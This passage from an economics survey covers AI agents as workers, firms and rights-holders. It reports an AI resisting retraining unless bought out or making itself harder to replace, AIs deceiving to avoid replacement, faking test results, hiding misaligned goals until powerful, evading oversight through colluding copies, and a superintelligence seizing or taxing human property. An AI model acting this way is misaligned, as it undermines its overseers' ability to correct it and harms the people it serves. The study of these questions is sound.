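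In Pinter's model, owners can also pay to verify what their agents do. If every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which gives the agents a new reason to divert. Moving some money from AI capacity to verification can make people better off, but spending more on verification doesn't always do so.

### What the contract leaves out

A principal may also fail to say what it wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a training reward as an incomplete contract. Training an AI with a flawed reward can make its interests diverge from the designer's, as a worker's can from an employer's, even though the designer sets the AI's goal and the two should in principle want the same thing. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to collect points by going in circles instead of finishing the race.

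Strong incentives can make such gaps worse. Schools can measure test scores more easily than creativity, so it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than a bonus for test scores. If a laboratory rewarded its medicine-designing AI for each new molecule, the AI would have less reason to spend time looking for side effects that the laboratory couldn't measure. A weaker reward might produce better medicines. This favours employment on something like a flat salary over work paid by results.

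Another option is to reward the AI for the overall results of the business. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI that tags photographs for a social network could also gain or lose reward according to the network's revenue and publicity. They compare this to selling the firm to the AI. The AI would have some of an owner's incentives, even though the company kept ownership and the right to make decisions.

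Human contracts have gaps too, but shared norms help fill them. If an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase appears in her path, she will walk around it, although nobody mentioned vases. She knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job. A robot whose reward covers only boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need to read and predict such norms, which vary from place to place. In a shorter version of the paper (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019), they add that people also feel guilt and shame, and suggest that designers could build something with the same function into an AI.

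The AI's designer might later discover a better goal and want to retrain it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people may have to "buy out" an AI powerful enough to resist, much as one party to a contract may have to pay the other to change it. Suppose the medicine-designing AI expects to achieve 10 by its present standards if it keeps working on malaria, and 4 if it accepts a new goal. It would want at least 6 in return, perhaps as a promise that another laboratory would continue the malaria work. It would also have a reason to make itself harder to replace before negotiating. An employer that could retrain the AI without its cooperation wouldn't have to offer anything.

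### When the supervisor is also an AI

The principal can also be an AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers systems in which one AI splits up a task and gives the parts to others. The supervisor doesn't automatically see what its subordinates have read or how they reached their answers. It could ask for all of this, but a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and may miss things in a long record. Checking everything could also take as much work as doing the task itself, which would defeat the purpose of delegating.

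This matters only if AIs want different things. Rauba and colleagues argue that they might, citing simulated workplaces in which models deceived people to avoid replacement. They divide such behaviour into two familiar economic problems. The first is hidden action, where an AI secretly works against its principal, like an employee who slacks off. The other is hidden type, where an AI behaves well until it has more power, like a used car with a fault only the seller knows about.

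Bonuses and monitoring are remedies for hidden action. They may not help with an AI that is hiding its type, because it will accept almost any terms that bring it closer to power. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest looking for behaviour that would make a badly aligned AI lose more than a well-aligned one, such as asking people for guidance. Suppose the job is worth 10 to either kind of AI, and the delay from each request for guidance reduces that by 1. If people's answers also block the badly aligned AI's plans, and so reduce the job's value to it by another 5 each time, requiring four requests would leave the well-aligned AI with 6 and the badly aligned one with -14, so only the well-aligned one would want the job. But the badly aligned AI could ask only about things that didn't affect its plans, and would then also be left with 6. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise this weakness,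 and think a workable test would have to consider what the AI asks about as well as how often.

Rauba and colleagues admit that it's unclear what counts as a contract between a person and an AI, or between two AI systems. They argue for using economic methods but don't test any of the remedies on real systems. They also offer little help in choosing an AI supervisor, since the supervisor could have hidden aims of its own.

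### When the principal can choose what the agent wants

Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that a principal might bring an agent's interests closer to her own through recruitment and training, but their model, like most principal-agent theory, treats the difference in interests as fixed.

Suppose training makes the AI in the original example value a working molecule at 3 for its own sake. The laboratory then needs to offer a bonus of only 2 to get the same effort, and its expected payment falls from 4 to 1.6. If the AI values success at 5 or more, it will make the effort without pay. By its own standards, it is at least as well off as when it received the full bonus, but it no longer earns anything it could save to buy computing power or a laboratory. Developers can therefore remove the AI's main route to independence without making it less satisfied with its work.

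But the training has to instil the right value. Suppose the AI instead values passing the laboratory's test at 5. It can design a good molecule at a cost of 2 or fake the result at a cost of 0.5, and either method passes with probability 0.8. Honest work is worth 0.8 × 5 - 2 = 2 to the AI, and faking is worth 0.8 × 5 - 0.5 = 3.5, so it will fake the result. The laboratory has saved the bonus but now has to find out what the AI values, which may be harder than finding out how hard it worked.

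Shaping an AI's preferences also helps the party that shapes them, which may not be the employer. A laboratory that rents the AI medicine designer has to accept the preferences its developer gave it. If the developer charges by the hour of computing, it might train the AI to be thorough well beyond the point where this helps the laboratory. The AI could then waste the laboratory's money while being perfectly loyal to its developer.

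## Models of firms staffed by copies of an AI

A company that owned the AI medicine designer could run thousands of copies of it. The company might put them all in one laboratory, split them among many small ones or let each copy sell its own designs. Principal-agent theory is little help in predicting which the company would choose, because the theory mostly deals with an employer who has one agent or a few. Several recent works are about how large a firm staffed by AI would grow and who would work in it.

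Imas and colleagues, whose six programmers appeared earlier, give the most detailed model. Every worker in it, human or AI, has some skill at tasks and a level of coordination, y. In a firm of m workers:

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y - 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing the work. It rises quickly in small firms and levels off at about 5.75. The last term depends on coordination. If y is below 1, this term shrinks as the firm grows, because workers spend more time in meetings, lose details when they hand work over and drift towards their own goals.

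Competence multiplies everything else. If the medicine designer became twice as good at chemistry, output would double in firms of every size, and the best size would stay the same. The best size depends only on the workers' average coordination:

best size = 1.75 / (1 - y) - 1

The human programmers have a y of 0.75, so the best firm size is 1.75 / 0.25 - 1 = 6 workers. At 0.96 the best size is about 43, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1, a bigger firm always produces slightly more per worker, but never more than 5.75 times competence. Above 1, output per worker has no ceiling. The table shows output per worker when competence is 10.

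| Workers in the firm | Coordination 0.75 | Coordination 0.96 | Coordination 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 23.3 | 24.8 |
| 6 | 27.6 | 41.5 | 49.4 |
| 43 | 21.5 | 47.5 | 66.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 43.6 | 81.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 33.1 | 114.8 |

Even with coordination above 1, output per copy rises slowly as a firm grows. In the last column, a firm of a million copies produces only about 40% more per copy than a firm of a thousand.

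Imas and colleagues admit that this formula is a little ad hoc. They use it for concrete numbers but prove their general results under broader assumptions. They think AI might coordinate better than people because people have limited attention, know things they can't put into words and have their own careers to think about. But teams of current AI agents coordinate badly, and they leave open whether AI will ever exceed 1.

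In a firm that mixes people and AI, growth can lead to more growth. Suppose half the workers are people with a coordination of 0.8 and half are AI copies with 0.9. The average is 0.85 and the best size is about 11. If the copies improve to 0.95, the best size rises to 13. Coordination is worth more in a bigger firm, so the firm now has a reason to replace some of the people with copies. If copies make up three-quarters of the staff, the average reaches 0.9125 and the best size is 19. When people still coordinate better than AI, replacing them slows the firm's growth.

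### Four kinds of AI

The paper's main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse scores. Because a firm's weaker skill limits its competence, either one has a competence of only 1.8 alone. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would beat each of these people individually, but a team of its copies would lose to a team of coders and writers that coordinated equally well. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of combining different skills "mosaic intelligence". Copies of one AI can't get it from each other because they all have the same weaknesses.

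The coordinators score only 1 at each task but 0.97 at coordination. A coordinator would earn 0.70 alone but earns 2.41 in a firm with six coders and writers, because the coordinator makes all of them more productive.

Firms can run any number of AI copies at a cost of 1 each, while a person who doesn't work gets 0.25. There are two markets to sell in, a deep market with practically unlimited demand and a niche market where buyers want at most 200 units, however low the price. The paper introduces four kinds of AI and calls the weakest minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence).

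| Kind of AI | Task skill | Coordination | AI firms in the deep market | The 12 coders and writers | The 2 coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | All work, for 4.15 | Both work, for 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | About 7 copies each | All work, for 2.90 | Both work, for 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | About 7 copies each | All work, for 0.39 | Both work, for 0.48 |
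| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | One giant firm | All work, for 0.41 | About half their labour is used, for 0.25 |
| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | One giant firm | All work, for 0.27 | Neither works |

Minimal AGI is about as good as the average person working alone. Nobody in the example loses a job to it, but the extra output lowers the price in the deep market from 0.30 to 0.20, and wages fall too.

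Supercompetent AI is better than everyone at every task but coordinates no better than before, so its firms are far more productive but no larger. The coordinators now earn more than the coders and writers. A coordinator earns 0.48, of which only 0.08 is for her work on tasks, where an AI copy is twelve times as good. The other 0.40 is for what she adds by helping the copies around her work together.

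Supercooperative AI has only average skills, but it coordinates so well that it takes over the deep market with a single firm. Human coordinators have little to offer it, though some still find work in the niche market, in firms made up only of people.

The coders and writers keep their jobs even though superintelligent AI is better than people at everything. Comparative advantage explains this, as it did for the laboratory director earlier. Running a copy costs 1, so a person can be worth hiring at a low enough wage. But their wage of 0.27 is barely more than the 0.25 they would get by not working. The paper covers only an AI just past the threshold of superintelligence, not what happens to these jobs if the AI keeps improving.

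Imas and colleagues raise what people get without working from 0.25 to 1 in their model and find that job losses can be gradual or sudden. If the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 and its task skill rises from 3 to about 3.3, a mixed firm gradually cuts its coders and writers from the equivalent of 4.6 people to none. If the AI's task skill instead stays at 4 and its coordination rises, all twelve keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human-only firms, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. Tests of the AI's coding or writing skill would not predict this, because that skill stays the same.

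### Why a giant firm needs enormous demand

A firm gains from being larger only if it can sell what it makes. In the niche market, fewer than four superintelligent copies could produce all of the roughly 187 units that buyers take. The giant firm appears only in the deep market, where each additional copy makes the others more productive and customers buy the extra output.

Even there, the firm may shrink again as AI improves. Suppose buyers want a million units of something, and the AI's competence is 10. Using the formula above:

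| Coordination | Firms | Copies in each firm | Copies in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | About 490 | 43 | 21,000 |
| 1.05 | 1 | 10,900 | 10,900 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 670 | 670 |

When coordination passes 1, hundreds of small firms give way to one with thousands of copies. After that, each improvement lets fewer copies do the same work. In practice, lower costs would reduce the price and people would buy more, but in the model demand is limited even when the output is free. Imas and colleagues find the same rise and fall. A market dominated by a single AI firm might therefore employ rather few AI workers. The copies it no longer needed wouldn't become independent, because nobody would pay to run them unless they had another use for them.

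Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. They think regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over in practice.

For now, they interpret their model as predicting smaller firms, because AI is skilled at many tasks but poor at coordination. They cite a study finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar companies of the same age, with a lower share of managers and beginners. This fits the model, but founders who build a company around AI may also differ from other founders in ways that keep their companies small.

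The model is also of little use for predicting who gets rich, because it assumes that an outsider could always offer to replace the existing firms with a better arrangement, so even a giant firm only breaks even. Entrepreneurship, in the sense of keeping a firm's profit, would therefore pay nothing, whether the owner was a person or an AI. A real monopolist that nobody could easily replace might keep a large profit, and an AI would then have much more reason to own the firm.

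### Cheaper markets

AI could also make firms less necessary. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents will greatly reduce the cost of finding trading partners, talking to them and making contracts. Coase used these costs to explain why firms exist. Much of the expense is human time, whereas an AI agent can ask for hundreds of quotes at once and has no reason to hurry a negotiation. In the paper's example, an agent starts bargaining in January 2026 over a holiday rental for summer 2027.

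They expect companies to change what they make themselves and what they buy, but don't claim that companies will generally shrink. Still, some could. If buying a molecule design became as easy as asking a colleague for one, a drug company could break up into a designer, a testing service and an owner of robots, which would deal with each other by contract. This arrangement seems much better than a giant firm for an AI that wants to work for itself.

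But small firms wouldn't necessarily mean independent AI. A market of a million small traders could consist of a million people, each with an obedient AI. The agents in this paper always act for a person or a company, and the paper explicitly excludes superintelligence.

It could also contain agents whose loyalties are unclear. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that a customer brings to a website from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the website lends her the way a bowling alley rents out shoes. The borrowed agent may know the website better but may also steer her towards whatever earns the website most.

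AI may lower transaction costs less than one would expect. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers may receive so many applications that finding the right person becomes harder. Sellers may also complicate their prices to thwart buyers' AI agents.

Bargaining could also get worse. Hadfield and Koh point out that people often do better when their negotiator is less eager for a deal than they are. With AI, each side could choose how stubborn its negotiator is. If a deal is worth 10 in total and each side builds an agent that refuses to take less than 6, no deal happens and the 10 is lost.

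An agent also has to know what its principal wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" of people search for partners on their behalf. The clones can search an unlimited population, but each is a slightly inaccurate copy of the person. If enough qualities matter in a partner, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves than by relying on a clone. The same might be true of a laboratory choosing a supplier by dozens of criteria, although a superintelligent agent would presumably make smaller mistakes.

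### Which cost falls faster

Suppose buying a task on the market costs a drug company 40 in searching and haggling. Organising tasks internally gets harder as the company grows, so the first task costs 1 to organise, the second costs 2 and so on. The company will, by Coase's rule, keep 40 tasks inside and buy the rest, because the 41st would cost more to organise than to buy.

| What AI does | Cost of buying a task | Cost of organising the nth task inside | Tasks kept inside |
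|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | n | 40 |
| Halves both costs | 20 | n / 2 | 40 |
| Halves the inside cost, cuts the market cost by three-quarters | 10 | n / 2 | 20 |
| Cuts the inside cost by three-quarters, halves the market cost | 20 | n / 4 | 80 |

AI lowers every cost in all three cases, but the company grows in one, shrinks in another and stays the same size in the third. The giant firm that Imas and colleagues describe is compatible with the small traders that might follow from Shahidi and colleagues' argument, because each paper concentrates on one of the two costs and neither estimates which would fall faster.

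Some of the abilities that would make AI firms efficient would also help AIs trade with each other. If copies of one system can share everything they know, they could do so even when they work for different companies. Agents that can read each other's code could also reach what Hadfield and Koh call a program equilibrium. Suppose two suppliers would each gain by cheating the other, whatever the other did, but both would do worse if both cheated than if neither did. Where a human supplier can only promise to be honest, an AI could run a program that cooperates if the other side's program is identical and cheats if it isn't. When both do this, neither gains by switching to another program, so they don't need a shared boss to keep them honest.

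Ownership might keep firms cheaper than markets. Two copies of the medicine designer in rival laboratories might be able to share their data in seconds, but their owners would forbid it. Inside one laboratory, they could share everything. Companies that owned AI systems would thus have a reason to grow that doesn't depend on how fast the systems communicate. If the copies instead owned themselves and had the same goals, they would have few secrets to keep, and it might hardly matter whether they coordinated through orders or contracts.

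Hadfield and Koh give further reasons to expect large firms. AI agents produce data as they work, and a company can use the data to improve every copy it runs. A company with more copies would improve them faster, win more customers and collect more data. An AI that is good at chemistry may also be good at materials or farming, which would let its owner expand into those industries. In a model that Koh developed with two other economists, falling organisational costs can cause a sudden change from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries. Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm doesn't necessarily have power over prices.

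### A company run by copies of its boss

Economic models usually leave out what such a company would be like inside. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tries to imagine this in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, though he says he is only 25% sure that the essay is roughly right.

His example is Google with an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on about 30,000 middle managers and on summaries of what they know. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all those managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and later absorb what they had learned. The company could also copy whole teams that had worked well together, or copy itself to enter a new industry.

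Patel's account suggests that, of two identical copies, the one given more time to think would be the manager. He expects companies to spend computing power where decisions matter most, and thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on its central AI. The manager's position would then depend on a budget that somebody could cut.

Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by the economist Zhong that gives another way to assign roles. A piece of work passes along a chain of decision-makers, each of whom may correct a mistake or introduce a new one. The one with the highest ratio of corrections to new mistakes should go last. Suppose a human manager corrects half of the mistakes she sees and spoils 5% of correct work, a ratio of 10, while an AI corrects 90% and spoils 3%, a ratio of 30. If 40% of the work starts out wrong, 4.6% ends up wrong when the AI checks last, compared with 7.6%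 when the manager does.

Hadfield and Koh think people will probably have the final say for now, but they don't think this is inevitable. In this example, having the human decide last leads to three extra mistakes in every hundred pieces of work, which an owner might accept to stay in control. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what a mistake is, but a manager and an AI with different aims might not.

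Patel doesn't think one company must end up doing everything. He follows the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that a company's internal plans need an outside test, and that profit and loss provide one. A very large company could get very good at hitting internal targets that no longer have much to do with what customers want. Human companies have this problem too, but it might be worse for copies of a single mind, since they could all make the same mistake with nobody inside the company to disagree.

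One of Patel's readers raised a different problem. A company that replaces an engineer with an AI saves her salary, but other businesses lose her as a customer. This matters for Imas and colleagues' model because its giant firm needs enormous demand. The model takes demand as given and doesn't explain where buyers get their money. If wages fell as far as they do in the example, spending would have to come from owners, governments or AI systems with money of their own.

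### Workers without wishes

In the model of Imas and colleagues, firms rent machines at a rate of 1, which covers the computing costs. A person won't work for less than she could get elsewhere, but a machine has no such minimum. The model doesn't give machines better offers, savings or preferences about their work, so it can't predict what an AI would choose. It also doesn't specify a hierarchy inside the firm. A giant firm in which one copy gave all the orders would look the same in the model as one in which a million copies worked as equals. The model can therefore predict how large firms will be, but not whether anyone in them is subordinate.

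Shahidi and colleagues describe similar agents, whose services they expect to be cheap partly because the agents get no satisfaction from being paid. The agents need to know what their principals want and when to ask, but they have no plans of their own.

Patel assumes that the copies inside a company want whatever the company wants, so he sees no conflict between managers and staff. He does see one between the shareholders and an AI chief executive. The AI would know everything that happened in the company, while the shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now. They would have the formal right to replace it but almost no way to judge whether they should. The AI would technically be an employee, but it could run the company much as an owner would.

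Hadfield and Koh come closest to treating the AI's wishes as something to explain. Besides the doubts about what training produces and the idea of AI agents with their own assets described earlier, they ask whether an AI would let people change its preferences. But they survey open questions and don't offer a model in which an AI chooses between a job and a business.

In a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, competition selects for something nobody wanted. Machines can make goods for people or make more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves too readily, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the others. The mutants spread until the whole economy consists of AI making AI, and people consume nothing. This can happen even if the machines don't want independence, as long as the mutants multiply faster than the machines that serve people.

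The formula of Imas and colleagues can at least show how much output an AI would lose by choosing to work alone. Suppose the medicine designer has a competence of 10 and would rather be independent. At a coordination of 0.75, it would produce 20.2 alone and 27.6 in the best team, so it would give up about a quarter of its output. At 0.96 it would give up half. At 1.05 it would give up more than three-quarters compared with joining a firm of a million copies. The better AI systems become at working together, the more output an independent one gives up, unless cheap and reliable contracts let it get the same benefits from outside the firm.

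## Whether an independent AI could earn a living, and who would build one

An AI that worked for itself would have to pay for its own computing. The medicine designer could probably afford this if it were the only one of its kind, but it might struggle if drug companies could hire any number of identical copies.

### What a worker earns when anyone can copy it

Suppose the medicine designer costs $2 an hour to run, and drug companies spend a total of $20,000 an hour on its work, whatever the price. Each copy rents its hardware and would need $30,000 to buy its own.

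| Copies for hire | Pay per hour | Left after computing | Time to save $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20 | $18 | 10 weeks |
| 2,000 | $10 | $8 | 5 months |
| 5,000 | $4 | $2 | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 | $2 | $0 | Never |

As long as the pay is above $2 an hour, someone can make money by running another copy. The profit runs out at 10,000 copies, when the drug companies still spend $20,000 an hour but all of it pays for computing. High pay attracts human workers too, but a new chemist takes years to train.

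Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted that clever agents would collect enormous rents, describes such an economy in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines that people learn to scan human brains and run them as software, which he calls "ems". Employers can cheaply copy any em that is willing to work, so wages fall close to subsistence, which for an em is mostly the cost of its hardware and energy. Ems have human personalities and might badly want to be rich, but that doesn't raise their wages.

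Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a related result about people in an economy where computers can do every kind of work and the supply of computing keeps growing. A person's wage eventually settles at or below the value of the computing that would replace her. If a chemist's daily work takes 50 units of computing, and each unit could earn $3 elsewhere, nobody will pay her more than $150 a day. She still earns something because computing is scarce and her work frees some of it for other uses.

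An AI doing the same job would also bring in $150, but it would use 50 units of computing, which cost $150. Restrepo doesn't consider an AI that keeps its own pay, but by his formula it would have nothing left after paying for the computing. The chemist does better because she doesn't have that expense. In some jobs, perhaps in hospitality, Restrepo expects people to keep working for less than the computing would cost. An independent AI that took one of those jobs would lose money.

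In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the computers. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers can now perform about 10^21 and might one day perform 10^54. An AI that wanted to be rich would therefore gain more from owning computers than from being skilled in a field such as chemistry.

### Ways to earn more than the cost of computing

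An AI could charge more if it had something its copies lacked. If the medicine designer had private records of 10,000 failed experiments, it could avoid dead ends a fresh copy would explore, and might charge $5 an hour when fresh copies charged $2. But anyone who copied the records along with its weights would have an equally good competitor. Restrepo finds a similar premium for people, who may earn very high wages until somebody automates the last of their tasks.

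A good reputation may be harder to copy. A drug company can't easily check whether a molecule is safe, so it might pay extra for an AI with ten years of honest results. The extra pay would also give the AI a reason to stay honest. Suppose it could gain $500 by faking a test but would certainly lose its reputation. A premium of $1 an hour would deter it if it expected more than 500 hours of future work and didn't mind waiting for the money. But customers might trust a new copy with the same weights, which would make the original's reputation worth less.

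Reputations depend on reliable records, but Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody has yet built the identity and registration systems that AI agents would need. They describe a model by Pei in which agents can tamper with their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down if the agents are long-lived but sometimes survives if they last for a moderate time, which is a bad sign for AIs that could run indefinitely.

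Owning assets would help more. If the medicine designer owned ten machines like the one it runs on, it could rent out nine of them for $18 an hour, however little designers earned. But someone would have to give it the machines, or it would have to be paid well for long enough to buy them. Restrepo suggests that governments could treat computing as a public resource and share out the returns, but an AI would benefit only if the law entitled it to a share.

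Whoever controls an AI's weights could also keep prices high by running fewer copies. In the table, 10,000 copies make no profit, while 2,000 make $16,000 an hour. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) argue that AI companies with market power would limit output to raise prices. The company would keep the profit unless the AI owned its own weights, and even then the AI would earn it only until a rival built something as good.

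An AI that earned exactly what its computing cost could still be independent. But with no savings, it might be unable to pay for computing after one bad month, whereas an employer could keep a useful AI running until business improved. It also could not save up to buy a laboratory, so it could become an entrepreneur only if somebody else put up the money.

### Who would make an AI with its own goals

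Supporters of legal freedom for AI think independent systems could appear in several ways. Developers might instil a slightly different goal from the one they intended. An AI could also outlive the person it was meant to serve. One trained to look after a billionaire's interests might, after his death, keep doing what he would have wanted and refuse orders from his heirs. Some people might create independent AIs on purpose, much as most parents want their children to grow up and lead their own lives.

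Some people also support AI autonomy on moral grounds. They argue that a mind as complex and capable as an adult human's should have an adult's freedoms, whether it runs on neurons or chips. They accept that people should be cautious about granting AIs these freedoms, since nobody has experience of such minds. But they think it would be wrong to build minds that exist only to obey, even if their owners treated them kindly.

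Sceptics ask who would pay for an independent AI. A few people might give one a fortune, but most customers who want a medicine would prefer an AI that does as they ask. An AI that spent a tenth of its time on its own projects would have to charge $2.22 for each useful hour to cover its costs, compared with $2 for an obedient one. A government could offer every independent AI a basic income, but people could then bankrupt the government by making more of these AIs, so it would have to decide how many to allow.

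Supporters reply that freed slaves usually had no wealth either, but gained some independence by working for wages. They see nothing wrong with an AI earning only enough to keep itself running, and think the first ones might earn more until copies filled the market. But the comparison is weak on pay, because nobody could respond to freed slaves' wages by producing thousands of identical workers.

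The sceptics are probably right about what most customers would buy. A small number of independent AIs could still exist, especially accidental ones, which don't depend on anybody wanting them. Customer demand also doesn't settle the moral argument, which is about what people ought to build.

### Rights as a way to keep the peace

If some AIs have their own goals, people will have to decide what to let them own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages because this would make humans safer, not because AIs deserve it.

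They think that without these rights, people and a capable AI with different goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 each. People might attack by shutting the AI down, and the AI might attack by disabling anyone who could.

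Trade could make peace more attractive. If the AI can sell molecules, keep the money and sue customers who don't pay, peace might bring each side another 10 over the years. Peace would then be worth 13 to each side, while a surprise attack would still be worth only 4. In this example, these rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because either side would still attack if it expected the other to, getting 1 instead of 0. Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict.

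The argument that rights would make an AI prefer peace is weaker if copies compete until they earn only the cost of their computing, because customers then get nearly all the gains from trade. If the AI's share were 0.5 instead of 10, peace would be worth 3.5 to it and a surprise attack 4. An AI might also become so capable that people had little to sell it, or use its property to prepare a later attack. It would have to trust governments not to cancel its rights, and several American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. But an AI with no rights has even less to lose by fighting.

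### A superintelligence that takes what it wants

Rights to property and contract matter only if someone can enforce them. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks how a superintelligent AI would treat people as they became less able to punish it. In his example, people own zinc that the AI wants for making paperclips, and the AI doesn't care at all about their welfare.

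If a government can punish theft, the AI will buy its zinc rather than steal it, as long as the threat is believable. People will punish a theft that costs them 50 if punishing it costs them 20, but they will put up with it if punishing it costs 80, and the AI can predict this.

An AI too strong to punish still has to think about next year's zinc. Suppose it can seize everything and get 100 this year, but only 10 in each later year, because people no longer see much point in mining. If it takes only part of the zinc, as a tax, it gets 30 every year. Thompson's condition for choosing the tax is:

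patience × (100 - 10) ≥ 100 - 30

Patience here is how much the AI values getting something next year, as a fraction of getting it now. The AI will choose to tax forever rather than seize everything if its patience is at least 0.78. At 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and seizing is worth 190, while at 0.5 the values are 60 and 110.

The same condition applies if several strong AIs control different territories and people can move between them. In that case, an AI that takes everything loses income because people leave. Thompson thinks a superintelligent AI would probably be patient, since backups could let it last indefinitely.

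Even an AI with only one chance to steal might choose to trade. People could mine just enough zinc for themselves and refuse to produce more unless the AI paid in advance. If buying zinc is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, it will pay if it values later delivery at least 60% as much as immediate delivery.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and it cares little about the future. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a very powerful one more dangerous. But he accepts that even a patient AI might enslave people, keeping them healthy so that they could work.

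Thompson's argument also depends on people producing something worth taking. He expects they would, because the AI might have better uses for its computing than mining zinc. But if robots could mine 50 units of zinc a year on the same land, the AI would gain more by seizing the land than by taxing its owners, however patient it was. A patient AI would also have more reason to invest in the robots.

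In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans points out that a new AI might have no power to seize anything, and would have to spend resources on acquiring that power. According to Thompson, Gans thinks the AI might hold back because it would need to delegate the work to other AIs that it couldn't control. It would then have the same control problem with those AIs that people have with it.

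An AI that lives by taxing people is independent, but more like a ruler than an entrepreneur. In Thompson's model, the AI trades like an ordinary business only if people can punish theft or refuse to produce.

### Machines that multiply

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) assume that people own all the self-copying machines and can unplug them.

Each machine in the model uses electricity to copy itself and to make goods for people. Its software determines how many copies it makes before it switches to goods. In an efficient economy, each machine makes one copy, to replace itself. For example, a machine with enough electricity for three units of output would make one copy and two units of goods.

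Now suppose a software error produces a mutant that makes 1.01 copies and 1.99 units of goods. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for mutants. A firm that owns a mutant then gains nothing from the extra copies and gives the mutant less electricity, so it doesn't spread. If buyers can't distinguish the machines at all, mutants get as much electricity as the others and their numbers grow by 1% each generation.

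Ely and Szentes also consider buyers who can measure, with a small error, how many copies a machine has made. If the error is never more than 0.1, any reading above 1.1 must come from a mutant, and buyers can scrap the mutant's copies. The table gives an example in which large errors are rarer than small ones.

| Copies each mutant makes | Share of mutants that buyers catch | Growth per generation |
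|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 |

Buyers eliminate the first kind of mutant, but the second kind spreads. Better measurement doesn't solve the problem, because a smaller mutation could still go undetected. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome is the one described earlier, in which people consume nothing.

The proof relies on errors near the maximum being extremely rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch 5% of the mutants that make 1.01 copies. The number of these mutants would then shrink, since 1.01 × 0.95 is about 0.96.

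*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post on an earlier draft, suggests other changes that might weaken the result. If costs rose as the machines multiplied, further spread would be harder. Mutants might also displace other machines instead of using up what people would have consumed. The post also suggests letting people offer the machines contracts as well as destroy mutants, but the machines in the model don't respond to rewards. The people in the model do little except buy, sell and allocate electricity, whereas a real government that saw consumption collapsing could ration the machines' power.

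None of the mutants owns property or disobeys an order, so an economy could stop serving people even if every AI in it still had an owner.

### Which dispositions get built and last

Developers can shape what an AI wants, so whether AIs prefer independence or service may depend mostly on which dispositions developers build and which ones spread.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between militaries will probably favour AI agents with undesirable traits. *The Selfish Machine* counters that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Wolves have to survive on their own, but breeders decide which dogs have puppies. People who decide which AIs to copy could similarly favour obedience and a lack of aggression, even in a ruthless market. The paper agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be very dangerous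 if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Biologists have since joined the debate with a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reported in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

Hanson's ems are an example of selection for willing service. Employers would mostly copy people who were unusually productive and willing to work hard, so most ems would come from a small number of them. Developers of other kinds of AI would have even more choice, since they wouldn't have to start from a human personality.

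But customers may also want traits that make an AI harder to control. Someone who tells an AI to make $1 million wants it to find its own way around obstacles. An AI that is good at this may come to treat its owner's orders as obstacles too, for the reasons given in the section on goals.

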